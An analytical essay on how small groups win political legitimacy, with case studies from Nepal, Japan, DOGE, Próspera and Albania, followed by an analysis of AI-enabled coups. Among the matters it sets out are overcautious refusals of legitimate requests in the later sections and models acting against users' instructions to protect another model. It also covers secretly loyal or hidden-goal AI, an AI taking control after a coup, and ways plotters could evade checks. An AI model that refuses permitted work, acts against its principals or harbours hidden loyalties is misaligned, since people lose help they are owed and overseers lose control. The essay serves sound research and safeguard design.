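In nearly all these cases, the people giving orders depended on others to carry them out. If AI could replace many of those who carry out orders, as some scenario analyses suggest, success rates from past coups would be a poor guide to future ones, because a ruler would need a smaller coalition and fewer officers would be guessing what the others would do.

The closest historical parallel to a machine that can't refuse orders may be a soldier with no ties to the crowd he faces. Rulers in Bahrain and Niger relied partly on foreigners, which suggests they would welcome enforcers who didn't sympathize with their opponents. But foreign troops also answer to someone else. Russia could withdraw its soldiers from Niger, and a company that maintains a government's weapons software might be able to withhold that software.

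States and their contractors own or build the most powerful automated weapons today. Non-state armed groups also use cheap drones, but mostly to cause damage, which takes much less than governing territory. On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that he also started a project on the future of warfare, whose co-directors include Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril. A few executives may therefore influence how the military uses such weapons, but they don't command them.

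The new command will still need people. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo under which the armed services must set up career paths in robotics and the command is meant to begin operating by 1 October 2027 under a four-star officer. The command also needs authorization from Congress, so elected politicians outside the Pentagon have a say in whether it exists. But according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate powers that are already available if Congress doesn't pass the legislation, so a group inside the Pentagon may be able to do a lot with the authority it already has.

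## Case reports: how small groups won or failed to win recognition

Most officers who receive the Pentagon's memo will follow it, although few have met the defense secretary and some could get away with ignoring him. They accept that he is entitled to give the order, and relying on this legitimacy takes far fewer resources than paying or threatening each of them.

### Opinion, belief and consent

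David Hume observed in his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government* that the governed are always stronger than the few who govern them, so governors "have nothing to support them but opinion". He thought this was true even of tyrants. A sultan of Egypt could force his unarmed subjects to obey, but he had to lead his own guards by what they believed.

In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Max Weber distinguished three grounds on which people accept authority: tradition (as with a hereditary king), charisma (the extraordinary qualities followers see in a leader), and legality (the leader won office under rules people accept). A new group has no tradition behind it. It may acquire charisma quickly, but a charismatic leader has to keep succeeding. Legal authority lasts longer, but usually someone already in office has to grant it.

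David Beetham argued in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) that legitimacy requires more than people's belief in it, since a ruler could produce that belief with good enough propaganda. He set three conditions. The ruler must gain and use power according to the rules, the rules must be justifiable by beliefs that rulers and ruled share, and people must show their consent through actions such as voting. Persuasive AI makes his argument more pressing. A campaign might use it to convince a million people that its leader is entitled to govern, but that wouldn't make her appointment constitutional.

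Public legitimacy also differs from recognition by established bodies. A preacher with a million devoted followers has no power to authorise treasury payments, and a central banker can raise interest rates even if few voters know their name.

### Nepal's vote on Discord

On 4 September 2025, Nepal's government banned more than two dozen social media platforms. Young protesters organized on Discord, a chat service for gamers that the ban did not cover. On 8 September, police shot 19 people dead. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day, as crowds burned government buildings. Hami Nepal, a non-governmental organization, ran the main Discord server, where members began debating who should govern.

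According to Gyawali (2026), in *Nepal's Gen Z Used TikTok and Discord to Win a Historic Election*, 7,586 of the Discord server's 154,300 members voted, and half chose Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. That is about 3,800 people in a country of nearly 30 million. Many participants lived abroad, and Nieman Reports' *Generation Discord* describes voters with cartoon faces and names like "Ghost". The Daily Star's *Gen Z chose Nepal's new PM in Discord ahead of official announcement* puts the count at 7,713 and says it is unclear whether the vote affected the formal choice. The president appointed Karki prime minister on 12 September.

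Dahal and Neupane (2026), who interviewed more than 25 people for *Five days, five questions*, found that the army had a larger part in choosing Karki as Nepal's prime minister than the Elcano Royal Institute's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord* suggests. Om Prakash Aryal, later Karki's home minister, told them that he had proposed her name at army headquarters, and that the protesters' representatives then formalized the choice on Discord. The Elcano article comes close to crediting the choice to a few thousand Discord users, presenting Karki as the server's consensus candidate, whom military leaders and the president then accepted.

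The army also helped decide who could speak for the movement. It asked the youth groups to identify themselves and name their representatives, and more than 20 came to headquarters on 10 September. One of them asked the army chief, Ashok Raj Sigdel, whether he was planning a coup, and he replied that he wouldn't have invited them if he were. Pokharel (2025), in *How Nepali Army stabilised situation and ushered in a new prime minister*, reports that the representatives nominated Karki after nearly nine more hours of talks the next day, and that Sigdel passed the nomination to the president. Some party politicians wanted a young member of parliament instead, but officials dropped that idea once Kathmandu's popular mayor, Balendra Shah, backed Karki.

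AI had a small role. Before the protest, organizers tested memes on ChatGPT and Perplexity to see which might catch on. Discord mattered much more, because it let strangers agree on a name within days. But the name would have meant little if a mass uprising had not already brought down the government.

Karki's appointment fitted Beetham's first condition badly. A lawyer who advised the president told DW that its legal basis was the "doctrine of necessity", which permits normally unlawful acts in an emergency when there is no reasonable alternative. Opponents filed 17 petitions against it, according to eKantipur (2025), and the speaker of the dissolved parliament called it unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to suspend the appointment while the case continued, as The Kathmandu Post's *Court declines interim order on government formation and House dissolution case* (2025) reports.

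The election of 5 March 2026 provided a much better basis for recognition. The Rastriya Swatantra Party (RSP), founded in 2022, won nearly two-thirds of the seats, and Shah became prime minister (IANS's *Gen-Z revolution changes Nepal's politics, but economy struggles to keep pace* (2026)). Hami Nepal's head, Sudan Gurung, had joined the party only weeks before the election, according to UNB. He won a seat and became home minister, resigned in April over his financial dealings, and returned in June after an inquiry found nothing unusual in his landholdings (Xinhua's *Sudan Gurung reappointed as Nepal's home minister* (2026)). The young negotiators at army headquarters had refused to let the RSP's chairman join their side, but six months later his party gave some of the movement's leaders a way into office that their server couldn't provide.

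Balendra Shah's government could still lose the recognition it won. The Kathmandu Post's *Balendra Shah administration goes fast with ordinances* (2026) reports that the government issued 13 ordinances in under eight months, all bypassing a parliament it controls. In December a column in the same newspaper, *The Balendra Shah government has a strong mandate* (2026), criticized forced evictions and a lack of transparency, and urged the government to audit its performance before it lost the public's trust.

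### Team Mirai in Japan

Takahiro Anno, a Japanese AI engineer and science fiction writer, took the more conventional route of founding a political party. He started Team Mirai in May 2025 and won a seat in the upper house that July. On 8 February 2026 the party won 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house with 3.97 million votes, or 6.9%, according to Asia Times. An encyclopedia entry, *Team Mirai*, lists 2,600 members that month, so the party received about 1,500 votes per member.

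AI was both a tool for this party and much of its message. When Anno ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024, an AI avatar answered thousands of voters' questions for him, and he came fifth. The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026) describes a party of technologists promising government chatbots and self-driving buses. In a July interview, Anno said that generative AI had made it possible to buy reasoning at low cost (News On Japan's *AI Will Change the Way Countries Are Run, Says Mirai Leader*). We can't tell how many votes any of this won. Team Mirai also stood out by opposing the consumption tax cuts that its rivals were promising.

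The party still had to pay for things that AI doesn't supply. 日本時事新聞's *チームみらい本部、初の収支報告で支出1億8619万円 ネット広告に4096万円* (2026) reports that the party's headquarters spent 186 million yen in 2025, or about $1.2 million. Election deposits, which candidates can lose if they do badly, took 45 million yen. Another 41 million went on online advertising, for which platforms charge the same even when AI writes the advertisements for almost nothing. Together, deposits and online advertising made up nearly half the spending.

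The electoral system helped too. Jiji Press' *Table of Seat Tallies in Japan Lower House Election (Final)* (2026) shows that Team Mirai won all 11 of its seats through proportional representation and none in the 289 single-seat districts. If there had been only single-seat districts, the same votes would have won the party no seats.

Established parties can change such a system. In October 2026, negotiators for three larger parties agreed on a plan to abolish 31 of the 176 proportional seats. According to J-CAST ニュース's *「新人や新しい政党が出てきにくくなる」安野貴博氏、比例31削減に反対* (2026), Anno objected that the cut would make it harder for newcomers and new parties to emerge. He welcomed another part of the plan, which would distribute the remaining seats more closely in line with votes. The net effect on his party is therefore uncertain.

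A party can generate a manifesto overnight, but it can fill seats only with people who registered as candidates in time. Even Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party, which won the February election, had too few candidates on its lists to fill the 81 proportional seats it earned. Asia News Network's *Japan's ruling party cedes 14 Lower House seats to other parties* (2026) reports that the party had to give 14 of them to other parties.

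### The Department of Government Efficiency

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's unelected team in the American government, by executive order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. It had roughly a hundred staff, many of them young engineers, so it was somewhat larger than a small group in the sense used here. The order required federal agency heads to give the team access to their agencies' unclassified records and computer systems.

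DOGE's reach came mostly from that instruction. When security officials at the foreign aid agency USAID refused to let the team into restricted areas, the administration put them on leave. An outside group with the same engineers and software would have committed a crime by logging in.

ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had written a program that used a language model to find contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The program read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and sometimes misjudged its value, treating some contracts worth about $35,000 as if they were worth $34 million. AI let one man sort through contracts that would otherwise have occupied a whole office. But a contractor lost its contract only because the department had the authority to cancel it, and would have lost it just the same if a clerk had made the list.

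Courts blocked some of DOGE's work, though often not for long. In March 2025 a federal judge found that its role in dismantling USAID probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court suspended his order within two weeks. DOGE staff had entered the US Institute of Peace with the help of the police, and in May another judge declared the takeover of the institute void. An appeals court suspended that ruling too. In June the Supreme Court let DOGE staff use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued, after lower courts had restricted their access. Most of these rulings only decided what could happen during the lawsuits, not whether DOGE had acted lawfully. The temporary rulings in DOGE's favour were still almost as useful to it as a final win, because an agency that has lost its staff and contracts is hard to rebuild even if a court later rules against DOGE.

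Musk left at the end of May 2025 and soon quarrelled with the president. He still had his fortune, his AI company and an enormous audience, but he no longer had any say over a federal agency. In November, Scott Kupor, the director of the government's personnel office, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a centralized entity, although its temporary organization was not due to expire until 4 July 2026. Some of its staff had already taken ordinary government jobs.

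### Próspera after Honduras changed its mind

Próspera, a private city on the Honduran island of Roatán, had its own charter, which sounds more secure than the favour of one president. It operates under a 2013 law that let special zones set most of their own regulations and taxes and create their own courts for commercial disputes. A small American company founded it with money from funds backed by well-known technology investors. Its digital tools are useful but unremarkable. People can become residents or register a company online, and firms can choose which country's regulations to follow.

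The city needed recognition from the Honduran state and got it. The neighbours had less say, because the law required no referendum in thinly populated areas. Residents of the next village, Crawfish Rock, feared the zone would eventually take their land, and opposition to such zones became a national campaign issue.

In April 2022 a newly elected Congress unanimously repealed the law. The company responded by filing an arbitration claim for $10.8 billion, nearly a third of Honduras's annual GDP, arguing that the state had guaranteed the zone's legal stability for 50 years. In September 2024 the country's Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the beginning.

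Próspera kept operating, and its managers dispute that the ruling applies to them. The company had the money for buildings, lawyers and a claim before an international tribunal, which may award it damages. An award could force the government to pay or push it to settle, but an arbitrator can't make Hondurans regard the city's rules as binding. In November 2025 voters elected Nasry Asfura, from the party that had created the zones. A friendlier president can negotiate with the company, but he can't overturn a constitutional ruling by himself.

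AI made almost no difference here, and more of it probably would not have helped. The company already had excellent lawyers but lacked support among people who could vote for the next Congress.

### Who answers for Diella

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister that would take over public procurement and make tenders free of corruption. Diella had begun in January as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents. The state's information technology agency had built it with Microsoft.

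The president's decree was more modest than the announcement and made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Albania's constitution requires a minister to be eligible for parliament, which software isn't, and the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. Diella appeared on a screen in parliament to deliver a reply, presumably approved by someone in the government, that the constitution refers to institutions at the people's service and not to "chromosomes, of flesh or blood".

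Suppose a construction firm loses a €2 million bridge contract because Diella, the AI minister, scored its bid too low. The firm can't cross-examine the software or vote it out, so it has to complain to the officials who ran the tender and then to a human appeals commission. These people can answer for the decision only if they understand the score, and checking it properly means doing much of the work that Diella was supposed to take over.

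The government gave few details of how humans would supervise Diella. In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors had the head of the technology agency placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegation doesn't show that anyone tampered with Diella. But even if an AI can't take a bribe, people who rely on its decisions still want to know who can change how it works.

### Would people accept an AI's decision?

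Rama was betting that people would trust a machine more than a minister, and some surveys suggest they might. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Madrid, 51% of Europeans favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm, although 69% of British respondents were against it. The answers may have reflected irritation with politicians more than confidence in algorithms.

People support AI less in experiments that describe a specific decision. In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) asked 572 people to judge decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone, or by both together. Participants tended to regard AI as illegitimate when it decided alone. When politicians decided with AI's help, participants rated the process and its results about as highly as when politicians decided alone, but they thought citizens had the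 most say when politicians decided alone.

The objection to AI may fade. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered a human judge fairer than an AI judge. The gap shrank, and in some comparisons disappeared, when the AI judge held a hearing and gave reasons that people could follow. People also seemed to worry more about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than about its inability to understand them. If so, better AI would remove much of the resistance, and this part of legitimacy would be a temporary bottleneck.

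Martin and Waldman (2022) found in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* that people rated companies' algorithmic decisions as more legitimate when the outcome was good. A right of appeal raised the ratings when the outcome was bad. Neither made much difference when the algorithm had relied on something arbitrary, such as the day of the week.

In all these studies, people read about decisions that did not affect them. Someone who calls an AI judge fair in a survey might think differently after losing her house in its ruling. The experiments also leave out who put the AI in charge. A court that adopts an AI judge under a law gives it the court's authority, but twenty strangers who offer the same software as a new court have no authority to give it. So the public may accept AI inside established institutions long before it accepts a new group because the group uses AI.

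### Where recognition came from

| Case | First decisive recognition | Main use of AI | Who could withdraw the recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal's organizers | Army and president | Testing slogans | Courts, then voters |
| Team Mirai | Voters, under existing election law | Answering voters, and the party's message | Voters, or a parliament that changes the law |
| DOGE | President | Sorting contracts | President, courts |
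| Próspera | Honduran state | Very little | Congress, Supreme Court |
| Diella | Prime minister and president | The office itself | Prime minister, parliament, courts |

Only Team Mirai got its decisive recognition from the public, though it still needed election officials to count the votes. In the other cases, an official acted first. This was quick, but the official's successor could reverse the decision. Nepal's organizers escaped that risk by joining a party that won an election. Próspera couldn't do the same because it had investors and customers but few Honduran voters.

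Imagining each case without AI gives a rough sense of how much it mattered. Nepal's uprising and Próspera's legal troubles would have gone much the same way. DOGE would have needed more staff or more time. Albania would have had the same procurement law but no AI minister. Team Mirai is the hardest to judge, because it would have lacked both its theme and its tools, and a party of a few thousand members might never have got the public's attention.

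Most of these events took place before the best current agents existed, so AI might contribute more to a similar attempt next year. The five cases are also famous ones, so they can show that a route exists but not how often it works. AI Steve, an avatar of a businessman who ran for the British parliament in 2024, got 179 votes. Denmark's Synthetic Party, whose programme was generated by AI, never collected enough declarations of support to get onto the ballot in 2022. There must also be many online polls for a new national leader that never came to the attention of any general.

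These case reports may also overemphasize the moment of recognition. On another view, a group can earn legitimacy by first doing something well. Shah is a fair example because he built roads and improved waste collection as mayor before seeking votes nationwide. Weber similarly expected charismatic leaders to keep their followers only while the leaders succeeded. AI should make this route easier by letting a small group deliver a useful service sooner and to more people.

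But the group has to be allowed to operate, or at least avoid being stopped for long enough to win recognition. Uber began in many cities without a taxi licence, and its customers then pressed politicians to change the rules. This worked well where officials hesitated. In 2017 London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence. More than 800,000 people signed a petition in the company's favour, but the petition didn't restore the licence. The following year, after Uber had changed how it ran the business, a judge granted it a licence for 15 months.

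## Scenario analyses: could AI replace the people on whom power depends?

Uber needed a judge to grant it a licence, and Nepal's protesters needed an army chief who would talk to them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most serious argument that such dependence may not last, in a report on AI-enabled coups that the research institute Forethought published in April 2025. They point out that people can withhold their cooperation from a ruler only while the ruler needs it. If AI and robots could do the work of soldiers, officials and employees, a handful of people might seize a country and keep it without anyone else's consent.

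They imagine an AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading, hacking and administration, and that can control robots. No such system existed in 2025, but they note that many researchers and industry leaders thought one plausible within five or ten years.

### Three ways to need fewer people

A president who wants to stop an election he expects to lose needs lawyers to draft the order, officials to close the polling stations and police to keep voters out. Any of them can refuse, resign or call a newspaper. If AI systems trained to follow his instructions had already replaced them, nobody would be left to refuse. In selectorate theory's terms, his winning coalition would have shrunk to almost nobody.

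Forethought thinks leaders could obtain this kind of loyalty openly. A president is often the formal head of the armed forces, so he can justify wanting military robots to obey him. The designers might train the robots to follow both the law and the president without deciding which takes priority, and a war scare might leave them no time to decide.

AI with a hidden loyalty could also appear to serve an army while secretly serving someone else. Forethought worries most about the heads of AI companies giving AI such a loyalty, because AI may eventually build its successors with few employees watching. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their goals. But Forethought called that deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult in 2025 to give a prominent model a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing.

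The last of Forethought's three risk factors is exclusive access to the best systems. Rising costs may leave only one or two leading developers. Once AI does a company's research, its leaders could keep the strongest models for themselves, since they would no longer need to give human researchers access.

Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects the most likely plotters, and all of these are inside groups. A small group of outsiders with a chatbot subscription has no army whose software it could specify and no ministry it could automate. Forethought is therefore mainly arguing that inside groups could escape the check their own staff place on them.

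Some routes to power would need no robots, at least at first. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes one such route, the executive coup, in which an elected leader gradually removes the limits on his own power. He thinks established democracies are fairly safe from military coups but less safe from executive ones, and cites Venezuela and Hungary as warnings. Leaders who attempt this have needed an ideology that many supporters could accept, but AI officials might carry out a policy without being given a justification.

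### What would have to be true

A coup that used AI and robots in place of people would need five things:

1. AI can do the work that a ruler's supporters do now.
2. There are enough robots or drones to replace the people who use force.
3. The plotters control these systems, and their opponents have nothing as good.
4. Everyone else fails to respond in time.
5. The AI goes on obeying once the plotters are in power.

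The five aren't independent, because AI that could run a ministry could probably also help to design robots and outmanoeuvre a regulator. So if each had a 70% chance of coming true, the chance of all five coming true could be much higher than the 17% it would be if they were independent.

The evidence that AI could replace people is strongest for intellectual work, where agents have improved quickly on the Remote Labor Index. Running an institution seems harder. In Andon's published trials, an agent forgot its own attendance policy, so it was not ready to run a shop, much less a government ministry. However, the agents in those trials were older than today's best.

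Forethought estimates that a leading company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of an AI if, by 2030, AI used computation as efficiently as the human brain, which is a large assumption. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

### Robots, automated policing and legal rights

Robots are much further from replacing people. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price, and that mass production could bring this below $1. At $18, a force of 10,000 robots working day and night would cost about $1.6 billion a year. At $1, it would cost about $88 million, which many rich individuals could afford. But robots would also need to become far more capable to match people at every physical task.

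Forecasts of robot numbers vary widely. By most estimates, manufacturers shipped fewer than 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2024 that annual shipments would reach about 250,000 in 2030 and 1.4 million in 2035. Morgan Stanley predicted in 2025 that about 13 million would be in use by 2035. Both banks were forecasting the market for robots that work in places like factories and warehouses, and both forecasts predate the AI progress of 2026. The Bayesian Investor blog predicts that robots will match human workers in about 2030, which is at the early end of forecasts.

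A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, and manufacturers could already supply a couple of thousand robots, but no robot can yet do a soldier's job. Governing a country afterwards would take far more machines, and if the banks' forecasts are right, there won't be enough until the mid-2030s or later. Drones are already plentiful (Ukraine alone made more than a million in 2024), but they can't search houses or run prisons.

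Automated policing will probably arrive one task at a time. Cameras already issue speeding fines, and software matches faces. Forethought points out that governments have many legal powers they lack the staff to use. Suppose a tax office can legally audit any of 500,000 firms but has inspectors for only 5,000 audits a year. With AI, it could audit every firm, or exhaustively examine the 500 whose owners fund the opposition. This kind of enforcement needs no robots, so it could spread within a few years.

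Automating arrests would require robots that can safely handle a struggling person and a public that will tolerate them. In 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed themselves about a week later after protests. Robots that routinely arrest people seem unlikely before the 2030s, though any date is largely guesswork. An authoritarian government might not wait for public approval.

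The timing of legal rights for AI agents is even harder to predict, because it depends more on legislatures than on engineering. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the European Commission never proposed it, and several American states have since passed laws against AI personhood. General legal personhood for AI before 2030 therefore looks unlikely in the European Union or the United States, though a small country that wanted registration fees could grant it sooner. The delay would hardly hinder a small group, because its AI agents can act through a company with one human director.

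### Control and surprise

Some people already have better AI than everyone else, because developers withhold their strongest models from the public. But a company's staff and selected customers can use those models, which is much broader access than if only its chief executive could. The prediction that access will narrow to a few people may not come true, since that depends on how competition and regulation develop.

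Governments don't automatically control the systems they buy either. In early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the American government use the company's models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. *The Dictatorship Eval*, by the political scientist Andy Hall, recounts that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over how the military operates. The dispute shows that a supplier can object, but it also gives a government a reason to look for suppliers that won't.

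Whether others could respond in time depends partly on how many forces the plotters need. AXRP's interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that one third of an army ought to lose to the other two thirds. Davidson replied that the third would lose only if the majority knew they agreed with one another. Singh found the same coordination problem in past coups. Davidson thinks even a tenth of an army might succeed.

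Davidson applies the same reasoning to machines. If 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% might be enough. Doing nothing is a natural safety rule. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to default to inaction when two of its highest rules conflict. That is sensible for a chatbot, but if most robots in an army followed the same rule, they would not resist the ones that kept acting.

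Forethought also imagines a company secretly building its own robot army. Today, this would take years and thousands of workers, some of whom would reveal it. Forethought expects AI to make the project faster and easier to hide, but the factories would still need land, metals, chips and electricity, and their suppliers might notice. The weak-link models suggest that these physical inputs would slow the project down, unless robots could already produce them. This is probably the most speculative route in the report.

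Society can also resist after a coup has succeeded. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where military rulers eventually handed back power because many people were dissatisfied and the country was doing badly. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI would weaken this resistance, because a ruler could replace the people who refused to work. He may be right about clerks and dockworkers, but foreign governments could still impose sanctions or send troops, as France did in the Comoros.

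### Would the AI obey its new rulers?

A plotter who relies on AI to seize power has to trust it to hand the power over. Critics of the report have argued that she couldn't easily use people to check on the AI, because most people would oppose her. Forethought partly agrees, accepting that if developers had unknowingly built AI with goals of its own, a coup might succeed for a while before the AI took control.

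Current models give someone plotting to seize power little reason to count on their obedience. In simulations using models from six developers, Anthropic studied both harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a harmful request, and cases in which a model acted against its user's instructions, for example to protect another model. Harmful compliance would help a plotter, but a model that secretly pursued its own aims might betray them. The scenarios were invented, so they don't show how often either would happen in a real government. Permanent obedience from an AI workforce is still a forecast, and a workforce that pursued its own aims would be a disaster for everyone else too.

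Some critics argued instead that if rule by AI would be ten times worse than rule by one person, preventing human coups might be a poor use of effort, because a human coup could end the race that makes AI dangerous. Forethought's researchers answered that most of their proposed safeguards, such as checking models for hidden goals, would reduce the risks of both human coups and AI takeover. They accepted that some measures might reduce one risk and increase the other, so each needs to be examined separately.

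### What changed after the 2026 models

In 2025 Forethought wrote that AI was too limited to help significantly with a coup. For hacking, that judgment was out of date by 2026, when Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Anthropic limited access to its own staff and selected organizations. Through Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, it gave companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase access so that they could repair their systems first.

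One commentator on Forethought's report concluded that Mythos had reduced the number of people needed to disrupt a country at a critical moment. The same applies to outside groups if they can get a comparable model. But a group that can disrupt an institution can't necessarily run it. Plotters also can't yet take power by hacking a robot army, because no such army exists.

The same commentator thought Glasswing was a responsible step but disliked the precedent of a private company choosing who could protect themselves. After Mythos, the immediate concern was therefore the few people who control access to the AI, more than the AI staging a coup. Hall likewise urges people to worry more about officials or company employees who might use AI to suppress others than about AI becoming a dictator.

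### AI that refuses

If AI replaces people who could refuse orders, developers could try to make the AI refuse instead. Anthropic observes in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 that power grabs have historically needed help from many people, such as soldiers and officials. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the constitution's comparison of Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

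OpenAI's rules overlap with this. In its 2025 Model Spec, the company promises that nobody may use its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the October revision left these red lines unchanged and added a section requiring models to support oversight, correction and shutdown. He thinks OpenAI relies on rules for what models do, while Anthropic puts more weight on their character.

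OpenAI is also wary of asking models to judge what is good for society. It explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that training models to choose which instructions to obey on that basis would mean judging morality at a very broad level. Hall has a similar worry about democracy. An elected government might have a legitimate reason for a request that sounds authoritarian, and a private company arguably shouldn't overrule it.

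In practice, models refuse rather inconsistently. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, sent 24 American and Chinese models 576 requests from users who wanted to gain power, reduce someone else's, or take it for themselves. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense and 23.6% of requests to take it from others. When a whole society would lose power, they refused 41.3% of requests and gave at least some help with the rest. Across all 576 requests, refusal rates ranged from 1.0% to 35.1% depending on the model.

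These figures don't measure how often AI would assist a coup. Many of the requests were ordinary, such as trying to win a licence that a competitor holds, and none specified an illegal method. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning and sent only one message each time. With all the power-related requests pooled, the models refused users who were already powerful somewhat more often than newcomers, which is mildly reassuring about inside groups.

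Hall's test is closer to a real abuse of power. In March 2026 he gave five models 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarians. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. Milder wording made the models only a little more compliant. But all five complied almost every time when asked to do routine programming work on a project with an authoritarian purpose. A human official in a large bureaucracy might also process a form without asking what it was for, but she could find out later and tell someone.

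Live in the Future's blog post *The Alignment Tax* reports that in a later run of 20 models, Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none. A plotter could therefore choose a compliant model, but might have to accept a weaker one. Refusal can also change from one version to the next. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that new GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to argue for extreme causes, whereas Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them.

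AI refusals can also protect people in power. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust or absurd, had a justified exception, or came from an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of the time, even though in most cases they recognized what was wrong with the rule. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* gives an example in which Claude Opus 4 declined to write material criticizing a government, partly because the material might put people at risk. Such refusals could leave an outside group without AI help in organizing a protest, while the government it opposed used a system built to government specifications.

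### Who can change the rules

Whether a model refuses a request depends on whoever trains it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that users and outside developers can't override the highest rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, but that the company writes those rules and trains its models to respect them. An article in Lawfare similarly objects to Anthropic's use of the word "constitution", because a political constitution limits the ruler to protect the ruled and Anthropic's document doesn't set out to do this.

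Anthropic tells Claude to refuse even Anthropic, but it also wants Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight. Claude can do both by acting as a conscientious objector, who declines an order without fighting the people who gave it. But the company could train a replacement that didn't object. When General Xu refused to march on Beijing, his army went without him. A developer could replace a disobedient model more quietly than China replaced Xu.

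Hall points out that tests of a public model can't detect this danger because they don't show what a company's leader could do with a private version. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and Forethought notes that employees at AI companies have had access to versions with few safeguards. A government could also demand different rules in a contract, or retrain an open-weight model and run it on its own computers.

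AI refusals are an obstacle for an outside group that rents a model, but a much weaker one for the leaders of an AI company or a powerful state, the people Forethought worries about most. Refusals would constrain these leaders only if others could see which rules a model follows and stop the leaders from changing those rules on their own.

### Safeguards and their limits

Forethought therefore wants to divide control over AI among more people. No single official should command enough military AI to stage a coup, so different officers would direct different units, or several people would have to approve any large operation. Armies should buy from several suppliers whose systems use AI from different developers, and make sure humans can switch those systems off. Forethought also raises the possibility of banning autonomous weapons from firing on their own country's citizens.

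The proposals for AI companies include published rules on how models behave, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and security that applies even to senior executives. Forethought proposes sharing strategic abilities widely and giving hacking abilities first to those who protect important systems. It opposes merging the leading projects into one national project unless other dangers require it. Such a project might be safer from foreign spies and reduce the pressure to race, but it would put the best AI under one authority.

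Using several suppliers works less well if Davidson is right that a tenth of the force might be enough for a coup. Suppose three companies each provide a third of an army's robots and one company's robots join a coup. The other two thirds can stop them only if they act. If their rules require them to wait, the coup could succeed with the third it has. Somebody would need authority, granted in advance, to order the remaining robots to defend the government, and that authority would make this person very powerful too.

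Forethought argues that safeguards can still help, even though a leader strong enough to attempt a coup might be able to abolish them first. Some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract with a supplier, need another party's agreement to remove. Forethought also expects many potential plotters to be opportunists who would try only if the chance arose. And since nobody yet knows who will control the most powerful AI, even ambitious leaders have reason to accept limits now that would protect them from their rivals.

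One commentator raised, without endorsing it, the more cynical possibility that a government that fears an AI-enabled coup might put its own allies in charge of the AI companies and claim to be preventing one. Forethought's proposal to give representatives of every major party access to information about the leading projects would make this harder, if the government agreed to the proposal before installing its allies.
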